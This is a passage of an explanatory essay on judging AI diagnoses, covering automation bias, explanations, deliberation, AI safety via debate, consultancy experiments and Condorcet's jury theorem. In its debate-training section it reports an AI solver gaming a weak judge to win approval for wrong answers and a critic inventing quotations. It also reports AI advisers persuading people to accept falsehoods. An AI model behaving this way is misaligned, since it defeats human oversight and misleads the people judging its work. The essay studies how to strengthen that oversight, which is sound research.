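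Instead, the physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. They later rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct answer for both was 50. A typical physician left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how many would have recovered without the drug. Likewise, a doctor who orders only the tests she expects to come back positive for tuberculosis may spend a lot of time checking the AI's recommendation with little chance of finding an error.

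### Longer conversations with the AI

In a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues reanalysed, people who talked to a language model did better than the model alone. But in the transcripts, longer conversations went with lower accuracy on the factual questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. Each additional message went with about 7% lower odds of being right, and people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all.

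This doesn't show that conversation made people less accurate, because people talk longer about questions they find hard and are more often wrong on them. But the pattern fits the strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspected, in which people answer when they know and otherwise defer to the model.

Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions, and a model is right on 70% of those 40 and 70% of the other 60. She answers her 40 correctly and copies the model on the rest, which gives her 42 more right answers. Her score of 82 beats the model's 70, although she evaluated none of its arguments. Overall, her agreement is evidence that the model is right, because she rejects its 12 mistakes on the questions she knows. On the other 60 she accepts every answer, so her agreement there is no evidence that the model is right. If a better model correctly answered all 40 questions she knows,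 she would catch none of its mistakes.

The strategy can't explain all of Bowman and colleagues' results. People also did well on questions about long stories they had no time to read in full, and they could hardly have known those answers in advance. The length of the conversation made no significant difference on those questions.

In an earlier experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question GPT-3.5 about difficult topics for about seven minutes per question. The model's initial answer was wrong on one of each person's four questions. People got 72 of these 192 questions right, so they failed to reject the wrong answer about 62% of the time. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they accepted about 82% of the right answers, so agreement was roughly 1.3 times as likely when the model was right as when it was wrong.

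Even that may overstate how well questioning works. In 20 of the 72 successes, GPT-3.5 had switched to the right answer, so people could succeed by agreeing with it. In 40 others, people drew out contradictions, combined what they learned from several lines of questioning, or did both. Questioning can therefore expose mistakes, but it depends on the AI being inconsistent. If an AI's wrong answers were consistent with each other, as a better model's might be, a questioner would have much less to find.

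Half of the participants read AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. This made them more accurate when the model's initial answer was wrong, but did not significantly improve their accuracy overall.

### Pauses and prompts to reflect

Another approach is to interrupt people before they accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces these "cognitive forcing functions" to medicine and aviation, where they include checklists, a "time-out" before a diagnosis, and a rule that doctors must consider an alternative first. With AI, they can mean delaying the advice, asking for the person's own answer first, or asking why the AI might be wrong. These measures can reduce acceptance of wrong advice, but the paper notes that people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

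Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, reports that a brief reflection prompt made students much less likely to accept wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. Students at a Chinese university answered reasoning questions, consulted ChatGPT for up to three turns, and then gave a final answer. The 114 students who completed the prompt just before their final answer accepted 39.7% of ChatGPT's wrong recommendations, compared with 62.4% for the 114 who used ChatGPT without the prompt. Ren also reports that the prompt did not lead students to reject AI advice indiscriminately.

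How much the prompt strengthened agreement as evidence depends on how often students accepted correct recommendations. If, for example, they accepted 85% of them in both groups, the ratio would have risen from 1.36 to 2.14. If the prompt had cut that rate to 54%, the ratio would have stayed at 1.36, and the students would only have become more sceptical. Ren's finding is more consistent with the first possibility, but it comes from students at one university whose reward did not depend on being right.

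Forcing measures don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three of them failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may need them most. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some studies found that forcing measures made automation bias worse, and mentions physicians' "alert fatigue". Doctors who see the same warning many times a day will probably learn to click through it.

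### Explanations that radiologists could check

Explanations could help people reject wrong answers by exposing bad reasoning, or they could make every answer look better. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. Some worked alone. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis in one of three formats: with little or no explanation, as a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or with step-by-step reasoning.

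Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked alone. Seeing only the diagnosis raised accuracy by 5 points and seeing the list raised it by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong.

The acceptance rates don't support that explanation very well. The table compares right diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with incorrect ones. For the list, acceptance means giving GPT-4's top choice.

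| What radiologists saw | Accepted right diagnoses | Accepted wrong diagnoses | Ratio for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 30.6% | 2.94 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 30.4% | 2.99 |
| Ranked list of five | 87.7% | 80.0% | 1.10 |

Radiologists accepted GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often when they saw its step-by-step reasoning as when they saw only the diagnosis. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, those who saw the reasoning accepted the diagnosis 94% of the time, compared with 81% for those who didn't. So the reasoning mainly seems to have made people accept more right answers, even when the reasoning was faulty. GPT-4 was also more accurate when it reasoned step by step (80%) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%), which would raise the accuracy of anyone who followed it. The step-by-step group still did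 better after a statistical adjustment for GPT-4's correctness, but not in the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format.

The list's poor result is surprising, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so doctors stop thinking of possibilities that aren't on it. But GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 cases wrong, depending on the format, so one or two unusually convincing mistakes could have changed the rates considerably.

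In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), 28 physicians each diagnosed five patients, first alone, then after seeing ten suggestions from an AI, and finally after reading the AI's reasoning. The suggestions improved their diagnoses, but the reasoning added no significant further gain. When the correct disease was missing from the list, physicians rarely improved, even after reading the reasoning. This is partly to be expected, since physicians can't pick the correct diagnosis from a list that omits it.

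### Explanations that people could not check

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) deliberately chose problems that people could not easily solve themselves. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were right, and people earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Each group had 25 people.

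| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Ratio for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| A summary of the AI's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| The AI's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures are less clear-cut. The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was 21 points both for people who saw these arguments and for those who saw the full reasoning, compared with 6 points for people who saw only the answer. The full reasoning raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged, while the arguments for and against also lowered acceptance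 of wrong answers. With about 100 judgements behind each rate, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

People's opinions were a poor guide to which explanations helped. They found the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, but only 56% of those judgements were right.

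In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned above a certain income. Written explanations from GPT-4o made people follow its predictions more often, whether they were right or wrong. Accuracy did not change significantly, even though people learned the right answer after every decision. Exploratory analyses suggested that more persuasive explanations may have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

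Older experiments may help reconcile these results. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) found that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. They accepted fewer wrong answers when explanations made mistakes easier to spot, and also when they could earn more by being right. A doctor who reads "there is a cavity in the upper right lung" can look at that part of the X-ray, but "the overall pattern is typical of tuberculosis" gives her nothing specific to check, so it can only make her more or less inclined to agree.

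### Discussing the points of difference

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, built a more structured form of discussion. People predicted whether applicants would get into a graduate programme. They first rated how much each factor, such as grades or recommendation letters, helped or hurt the applicant. The AI then showed its own ratings and discussed the biggest differences with the person. Both could change their ratings before the person decided. A comparison group received the AI's prediction with a conventional explanation.

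People in the discussion group accepted 47% of wrong predictions, compared with 65% in the comparison group. They accepted 68% of right predictions, compared with 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ratio for agreement was therefore about 1.45 in the discussion group, compared with 1.09, and accuracy was 60%, compared with 52%. Unlike most of the explanations described above, the discussion clearly reduced acceptance of wrong predictions without making people reject nearly everything.

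Of the 48 people in the discussion group, 21 said the discussion helped them identify problems with the AI's views, and 15 noticed that the AI was marking applicants down because of their country. The discussion group trusted the AI less than the comparison group did, which was an improvement in this case.

The discussion took a median of 236 seconds per decision, while the comparison group took 33. So the experiment can't show whether the structure helped or whether people would have done as well with three extra minutes to think. Ma and colleagues also chose applicants who were hard to judge, and the AI was right about only half of them. They warn that the benefit may not carry over to a more accurate AI. At the clinic, where the AI is usually right, a discussion that made doctors a little more sceptical of everything could lead them to miss more correct diagnoses than it helped them reach.

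### What to give reviewers, how long to allow and what to log

The clinic would probably do best to start with an AI that ties each claim to something the doctor can look at, such as a line in the notes or an area of the X-ray, and that names the strongest evidence against its own diagnosis. The radiology results are a reason to be careful with long ranked lists. Before researching a diagnosis, the doctor could also write down what she would expect to find if it were wrong. If she writes that lung cancer would probably show up on a CT scan, a clear scan is evidence against lung cancer. If she can't think of anything to look for, finding nothing should hardly affect her confidence.

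To decide how long to allow, the director could use old cases with laboratory results and randomly give doctors five or fifteen minutes to review each one. With about 90 judgements of wrong diagnoses in each group, the director would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance from 70% to 50%. The longer review is worthwhile if it reduces acceptance of wrong diagnoses much more than acceptance of right ones. If acceptance of both rises, doctors are mostly using the extra time to convince themselves that the AI is right.

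Doctors will probably spend less of this time on cases where the AI agrees with them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people spent only about half as long on their second decision when the AI agreed with their first. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who agreed with an AI's conclusion were less likely to notice errors in its reasoning. Doctors will therefore tend to give the least scrutiny to mistakes they share with the AI. The clinic could counter this by requiring a full review of some randomly chosen cases in which the doctor and the AI agreed from the start.

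The time logged is a poor measure of scrutiny. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, people took four times as long when the AI gave a written explanation as when it gave none, and they may have spent much of that time reading. It would be more useful to record the doctor's diagnosis and confidence twice more after her first answer, once just after she sees the AI's answer and again after her research. The director could then see whether the research changed her mind or only made her surer.

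The log should also record what the doctor checked and whether it supported the diagnosis, contradicted it or did neither. She should be able to answer "I couldn't check this." With laboratory results for enough of these cases, the director could calculate one likelihood ratio for agreements where the doctor found evidence for the diagnosis and another for agreements where she merely found no evidence against it.

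## Having a second AI argue the other side

A doctor who finds nothing wrong with an AI's diagnosis may not have known where to look. A second AI could look for errors on her behalf. The first AI argues that the patient has tuberculosis, the second argues for lung cancer, and each has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out. The doctor then decides which is right. AI safety researchers have studied debates like this mainly as a way to train AI systems, but a debate could also make a doctor's agreement better evidence that a diagnosis is correct.

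### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the version that most later work builds on. Two AIs each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A person reads the exchange and decides who won. One AI can win only if the other loses, so each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where a human judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge sees only this one line of argument, because going through every consideration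 for and against Alaska and Bali would take far too long. If both debaters are good, she can assume that neither had a better reply.

This works only if, as Irving and colleagues put it, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A mathematical example shows why that might be true. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below a million, and the judge can only add numbers and check whether a single number is prime. Alice must also state how many primes lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that the two counts add up to her total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the counts must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. Alice then has to split that half. After about 20 splits they disagree about one number, which the judge can check. Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any question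 in a class called PSPACE. Most computer scientists believe that this class is much larger than NP, the class of questions whose answers such a judge could check without a debate.

Something similar could happen at the clinic. The first AI says a shadow in the upper lung indicates active tuberculosis. The second points out that the same shadow appears on an X-ray from six years ago. The first then has to explain why an active infection would look the same for six years, and the doctor can compare the two images herself.

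But medical arguments don't always lead to something the doctor can check. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) asked whether the assumption would hold for statements that are hard to fact-check, and whether people could judge debaters who were better than them at persuasion and deception. Irving and colleagues themselves worried that people tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe, and that they may not understand a technical debate well enough to see who has won.

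### What a verdict is worth

In most debate experiments, the judge chooses between two answers, one of which is right. Suppose the judge's accuracy is *a*, and she makes mistakes equally often whichever answer is right. When the recommended answer is right, she chooses it with probability *a*. When it is wrong, she chooses it only by mistake, with probability 1 − *a*. Therefore:

likelihood ratio = a / (1 − a)

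An accuracy of 84% gives a ratio of 0.84/0.16, or about 5.3. An accuracy of 58% gives about 1.4, close to the 1.36 that the clinic's doctors achieve without a debate. If the director starts out 80% confident in a diagnosis, a verdict in its favour would raise that confidence to 95% in the first case and 85% in the second.

Researchers usually measure what the second AI contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and the judge can question it. In standard consultancy, researchers assign the AI the right answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time. In "open" consultancy, the AI argues for whichever answer it prefers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect in a consultancy. The clinic's doctors are in an open one, since nobody tells their AI which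 diagnosis to defend.

The formula above usually doesn't suit consultancy, because judges who hear only one side tend to lean towards it and so make more mistakes when the consultant is wrong than when it is right. The ratio therefore has to come from the two acceptance rates.

### Debates about stories the judge had not read

In early experiments with human debaters and judges, which allowed only one or two turns of argument, debate did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, also used people in every role and had more success. Their 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.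 The judge could end the session at any time, but each extra round slightly lowered her score.

Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded them 40% of the time. The 74% accuracy implies that consultants arguing for the right answer persuaded them about 88% of the time, so judges were about 2.2 times as likely to agree with a consultant who was right as with one who was wrong. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In a debate, the opponent would have had a strong reason to quote that evidence.

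Michael and colleagues also had GPT-4 play the debaters and consultants, and found no clear benefit from debate. Judges were right 78% of the time after AI debates and 80% after AI consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding useful quotations and at responding to its opponent. It was also unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers, so judges accepted only 13% of them, compared with 74% of the right answers it argued for. Current AI systems are unlikely to be so unconvincing, given how often Jones and colleagues' AI advisers persuaded people to accept false answers.

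Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question. For each turn, they had a model write 16 versions of its argument and used another AI to choose the most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancies and 60% without help. The judges made more mistakes when the consultant was wrong, so the ratio for agreeing with a consultant must have been lower than the 3.5 the formula gives.

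| Who argued | Accuracy after debate | Ratio for the verdict | Accuracy after consultancy | Ratio for agreement with the consultant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2023 experiment | 84% | 5.3 | 74% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4, 2023 experiment | 78% | 3.5 | 80% | 5.7 |
| Models selecting persuasive arguments, 2024 experiment | 88% | 7.3 | 78% | Below 3.5 |

Judges' confidence was also a better guide to their accuracy after a debate. When Khan and colleagues left out verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained and accuracy rose to 94%, a ratio of about 16 correct verdicts to each wrong one. But Michael and colleagues' judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure.

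Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the arguments were, using AI models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. If the same is true of people, a developer who trains an AI to win doctors' approval would do less damage by training it against an opponent.

Both experiments relied heavily on the genuine quotations. Without them, as Khan and colleagues acknowledge, a dishonest debater could invent a different story, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell. The debates may therefore have helped mostly by showing the judge the right passages, rather than by improving her reasoning about evidence she already had.

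### When the judge can see everything

At the clinic, the doctor has the same notes and X-rays as the AI. The closest evidence comes from *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), which used AI models as judges on nine sets of questions. In some sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In others, such as mathematics and logic problems, the debaters and the judge had the same information.

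Debate beat standard consultancy throughout. When the debaters had an article that the judge lacked, debate also beat having the judge answer alone, but judges did better still when they could read the article themselves. When judges had the same information as the debaters, those weaker than the debaters did little or no better with debate than alone. The strongest judge, which was the same model as the debaters, did slightly worse on the text questions after a debate.

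Kenton and colleagues also examined cases where the AI argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. In open consultancy, judges were about equally likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the answer was right. When the AI faced an opponent, judges accepted somewhat fewer of its right answers and far fewer of its wrong ones. Overall accuracy stayed about the same or fell in most comparisons.

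Agreement can become much more informative while accuracy stays the same, as an invented version of the clinic's figures shows. Suppose every patient has one of two diseases, and the doctors accept 76 of the AI's 80 right diagnoses and 14 of its 20 wrong ones. They are right in 82 cases, including the six in which they reject a wrong diagnosis. After debates, they accept 68 of the right diagnoses and only six of the wrong ones. They are still right in 82 cases, so measuring accuracy alone would show no benefit from the debates. But the ratio has risen from 1.36 to 2.83, and agreement now raises the director's confidence from 80% to 92% instead of 84%.

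In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tried to explain why debate helps in some settings and not in others. One AI solved a programming or logic problem, and a second AI could agree with the solution or criticise it. A weaker AI then judged whether the solution was correct. The critic clearly helped in three of five combinations of models and made no difference in the other two. Where it helped, judges accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer wrong solutions and rejected about as many right ones as they did without a critic.

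In the three successful combinations, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the disagreement. Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, but it makes sense that both conditions would apply to people too. A doctor gains little from a critic that is no better than she is at spotting a misdiagnosis, or from a good critic whose points she doesn't check.

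Elasky and colleagues found that further rounds of argument after the first criticism made no measurable difference to their judges. Kenton and colleagues found no significant benefit from three rounds instead of one, and Khan and colleagues' human judges did no better when they could question the debaters. One good objection may therefore be almost as useful to the clinic as a full debate, and would take the doctor much less time.

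### Judges who already have an opinion

Judges of the science-fiction questions had no reason to prefer either answer at the start. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people who did have strong views, one of Irving and colleagues' main worries. Participants judged claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Some accepted the scientific consensus on these topics and others were sceptical of it. They answered once, spent three rounds with either one AI or two opposing ones, and then answered again.

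Debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two subjects. On COVID-19, where the gap was largest, debate raised accuracy from 63% to 70%, while accuracy after consultancy was about 60%. The difference was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for sceptics, though the figure for sceptics was not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues also found that human judges gained from debate but not from consultancy.

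These accuracies give a ratio of about 2.3 for a verdict after debate. The ratio for agreeing with a consultant was only 1.3, because people accepted 84% of the right answers that consultants defended and 63% of the wrong ones. A match between the consultant's answer and the same people's first answers would have had a ratio of about 1.6, so talking to a single AI again made agreement less informative.

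The published figures also make it possible to work out how often people changed their answers in the COVID-19 sessions.

| Judges | Format | Changed a wrong first answer | Changed a right first answer | Ratio for a change of mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 42% | 36% | 1.2 |
| Mainstream | Debate | 43% | 13% | 3.2 |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 49% | 25% | 1.9 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 46% | 17% | 2.7 |

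Debate corrected wrong answers about as often as consultancy did, but people were much less likely to abandon right ones. A single AI could easily talk someone with mainstream views out of a claim they knew was true, but they usually kept their belief when another AI argued for it. A second AI could likewise help a doctor keep a correct first diagnosis by arguing for it.

Even after debate, people were wrong about 30% of the COVID-19 claims and remained overconfident, though less so than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues gave both AIs relevant scientific sources to cite, so the debaters had good evidence. That is a more favourable setting than a diagnosis whose decisive test result doesn't exist yet.

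### When both sides sound convincing

A debate can fail if judges respond to how the debaters argue instead of what they show. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues tested this with 369 people and debates about four detective stories (*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, 2026). In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Each person read one debate without having read the story, chose a suspect, and earned an extra 50 cents if they chose correctly.

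The researchers rewrote some of the arguments to include one of four rhetorical devices:

- Anchoring, which gives undue weight to information that the judge has already seen.
- Fallacies, such as misrepresenting the other side or presenting a false choice.
- Jargon, which makes an argument sound more expert without adding any evidence.
- Verbosity, which makes the argument longer and adds a further supporting reason.

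In half of the rewritten debates, the side accusing the culprit used the device, and in the other half the opposing side did. On average, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side using a device (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), so moving a device from one side to the other would change the verdict by about twice that, or 17 points. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for verbosity, but none was statistically significant on its own. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that such devices can sway judges, but doesn't show which ones do.

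The average effect may be larger than in ordinary debates, because Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues first tested the rewritten debates on six AI judges and kept only those in which the device swayed at least one judge and had the opposite effect on none. But an AI that learns to win debates would also keep the devices that work.

If the clinic's first AI used such devices and the second did not, the doctors would accept more right diagnoses and more wrong ones. Starting from an accuracy of 84%, a shift of 8.6 points would raise acceptance to about 93% for right diagnoses and 25% for wrong ones. The ratio of these two rates would fall from 5.3 to 3.8, but agreement would still be far better evidence than it is at the doctors' current ratio of 1.36.

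The judges' overall accuracy is more worrying than the effect of the devices. They were right 63% of the time when the AI accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. If the two groups were about the same size, average accuracy was only about 52%, a ratio of 1.1, so an onlooker could learn almost nothing from these debates about who had committed the crime.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues attribute the gap between 63% and 41% to speaking order. But the culprit's accuser spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two, and the order within a story never changed. The second pair of mysteries may have been harder, and the experiment can't distinguish that explanation from an effect of speaking order. A clinic could easily avoid this problem by choosing at random which AI goes first for each patient.

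The researchers also made the stories difficult on purpose. In each one, the false accusation was against the innocent suspect whom readers most often believed guilty. The debaters drew on the same facts and could always offer another interpretation of them. Similarly, if a patient's symptoms and X-ray fit both tuberculosis and lung cancer, two skilled AIs could argue for hours without giving the doctor a good reason to prefer either diagnosis.

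People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who didn't. This fits the earlier experiments, where judges did best when they had genuine quotations to examine. It doesn't prove that attention to physical evidence made people more accurate, because some mysteries may have had more useful physical evidence than others.

### Training AIs to debate

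So far, the debaters had been told to argue well but had not been trained to win debates. Training could make debates more useful by teaching the AIs to find better objections, but it could also teach them to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this on mathematics problems. One copy of a model wrote a solution and another criticized it. A weaker AI judged whether the solution was right. The researchers rewarded the solver when the judge approved the solution and the critic when the judge rejected it. The judge did not change during training. For comparison, they trained a solver the same way without a critic.

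Without a critic, the solver gradually learned to win approval for wrong answers. Its solutions included comments that imitated the judge, and its accuracy fell while its reward rose. With a critic, the judge remained much better at recognising wrong answers. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained with an answer key. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

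The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials without a word limit, its criticisms grew much longer, and it won on almost every problem. The researchers had to limit them to 50–150 words, which sometimes left too little room to explain a subtle mistake. When they made the judge weaker, the critic often invented quotations or falsely accused the solver of misreading the question. Letting the solver reply undid much of the harm, so further rounds of debate may matter more when the judge is weak.

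The judge was an AI, so these results are only indirect evidence about people. A doctor may fall for different tricks than a small language model would. The mathematics problems also had definite answers, which made mistakes easier to demonstrate than in many medical disputes. But the results do show that an AI still has an incentive to mislead when it faces a critic, and that the critic has one too. A critic that talks doctors out of correct diagnoses could do as much harm as an AI that recommends wrong ones persuasively.

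### Whether a critic would help the clinic

A critic makes the doctors' agreement more informative only if it changes their minds more often when the first AI is wrong. Without one, they accept 95% of right diagnoses and 70% of wrong ones. Suppose a critic talks them out of 60% of the wrong diagnoses they would have accepted, and 10% of the right ones. They would then accept about 86% of right diagnoses and 28% of wrong ones, raising the ratio between the two acceptance rates from 1.36 to about 3.1.

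Now suppose the critic merely sounds good and talks the doctors out of 30% of the diagnoses they would have accepted, whether right or wrong. They would accept about 67% of right diagnoses and 49% of wrong ones. Both rates fall by the same proportion, so agreement would still be 1.36 times as likely when the diagnosis was right as when it was wrong. But the doctors would reject 23 more of the 80 right diagnoses, which would make their rejections much weaker evidence that the AI was wrong. They might well feel they were checking the AI more thoroughly.

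Which of these is closer to the truth depends partly on whether the critic knows something the first AI doesn't. In the experiments with stories, one of the two answers was always right, and the researchers made sure that somebody argued for it. A clinic can't guarantee that either answer is right. If a patient has a fungal infection, a debate over whether it is tuberculosis or lung cancer can only end in a wrong diagnosis. Two copies of the same model may also make the same mistake about an old scar, in which case neither will point out the mistake.

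Before using a critic, the clinic could test it on old cases that have laboratory results. The critic would first label each of the AI's diagnoses as right or wrong, without help from doctors. If it isn't more accurate than the doctors, it probably won't help them much. If it is, the director could compare doctors' acceptance rates with and without its criticism, as with shorter and longer reviews.

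The critic should be free to agree with the first AI or to suggest a disease that neither it nor the doctor has considered. Forcing the critic to object every time would produce many weak objections, and doctors would probably learn to ignore them. A strict word limit would reduce any advantage from length. Like the first AI's claims, each objection should point to something the doctor can examine.

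## Counting the agreement of many people

Instead of adding a second AI, the director could ask more doctors. One doctor's agreement with the AI might raise the director's confidence a little. How much more the agreement of twenty should raise it depends on whether the doctors tend to make the same mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet published the classic argument for large groups in 1785. It assumes that people choose between two answers, that each person has the same probability of being right, which is above one half, and that one person being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. Under these assumptions, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time in a group of three, 83% in a group of 21 and 98% in a group of 101. In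 the largest group, about 61 people should be right, and the majority is wrong only if that number falls to 50 or fewer, which is unlikely.

Suppose each of the twenty reviewers accepts 95% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones, so that one reviewer's acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the director can multiply these ratios, and the agreement of all twenty has a ratio of 1.9²⁰, or about 376,000. For an AI that is right in 80 cases out of 100, the chance that a unanimously accepted diagnosis is wrong would then be about one in 1.5 million. That chance is too small to be believable, and the assumption to doubt is that the errors are independent.

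### What a shared adviser does to unanimity

The twenty reviewers all look at the same X-ray and read the same argument from the same AI. Suppose 30% of the AI's wrong recommendations come with an argument that convinces everyone. The reviewers will then agree unanimously with at least 30% of the wrong recommendations. Even if they also agree unanimously with every right one, a right recommendation is at most 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as likely to win unanimous agreement as a wrong one, however many reviewers the director adds.

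The table shows how quickly a panel reaches that limit. Each reviewer still accepts 95% of right recommendations and 50% of wrong ones on average. But in the last two columns, 30% of wrong recommendations are just as convincing as right ones, and reviewers accept about 31% of the rest.

| Reviewers, all agreeing | Ratio if errors are independent | Chance the AI is right | Ratio with shared misleading arguments | Chance the AI is right |
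|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 | 88% | 1.9 | 88% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 96% | 3.1 | 93% |
| 5 | 24.8 | 99% | 3.3 | 93% |
| 20 | 376,000 | Over 99.999% | 3.3 | 93% |

The last column stops at 93% because some wrong diagnoses look just like right ones. In 100 cases, the AI makes 80 right diagnoses and 20 wrong ones. A large panel will reliably expose the 14 ordinary errors but not the six convincing ones, so 80 of the 86 diagnoses that survive are right. That is a useful improvement on the AI's 80%, but most of it comes from the first three reviewers.

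Deference can also turn a majority against the truth. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses, and each doctor working alone is right with probability *p*. With probability *r*, she drops her own view and adopts the AI's. When the AI is wrong, she ends up right only if she was right alone and didn't defer, which has a probability of (1 − *r*)*p*. A large majority will outvote the AI only if this is more than one half:

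r < 1 − 1/(2p)

If doctors are right 75% of the time on their own, a majority vote is better than a single doctor at rejecting an AI's wrong diagnosis only when fewer than a third of doctors defer to the AI. If 40% defer, a single doctor rejects a wrong diagnosis 45% of the time, but a majority vote of 101 doctors rejects it only about 16% of the time.

A shared influence doesn't always have this effect. In *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, Estlund argues that an opinion leader does not by itself settle whether people's votes are independent. In *Independent opinions*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four kinds of independence. Which one applies depends on what evidence people share and how they influence one another.

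Dietrich, in *Epistemic Democracy With Defensible Premises*, proposes to rescue independence by considering a single case and holding fixed everything the voters share. If the doctors all judge the same patient from the same X-ray and the same AI argument, their remaining mistakes may well be independent. But if the X-ray shows an old scar that looks like active tuberculosis, each doctor may be more likely to be wrong than right, which violates Condorcet's other assumption, competence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, call this a fundamental tension between independence and competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* entry, some later theorems therefore imply, unlike Condorcet's, that a small group can be the best size and that even an enormous group can remain fallible.

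### Agreement that only feels like confirmation

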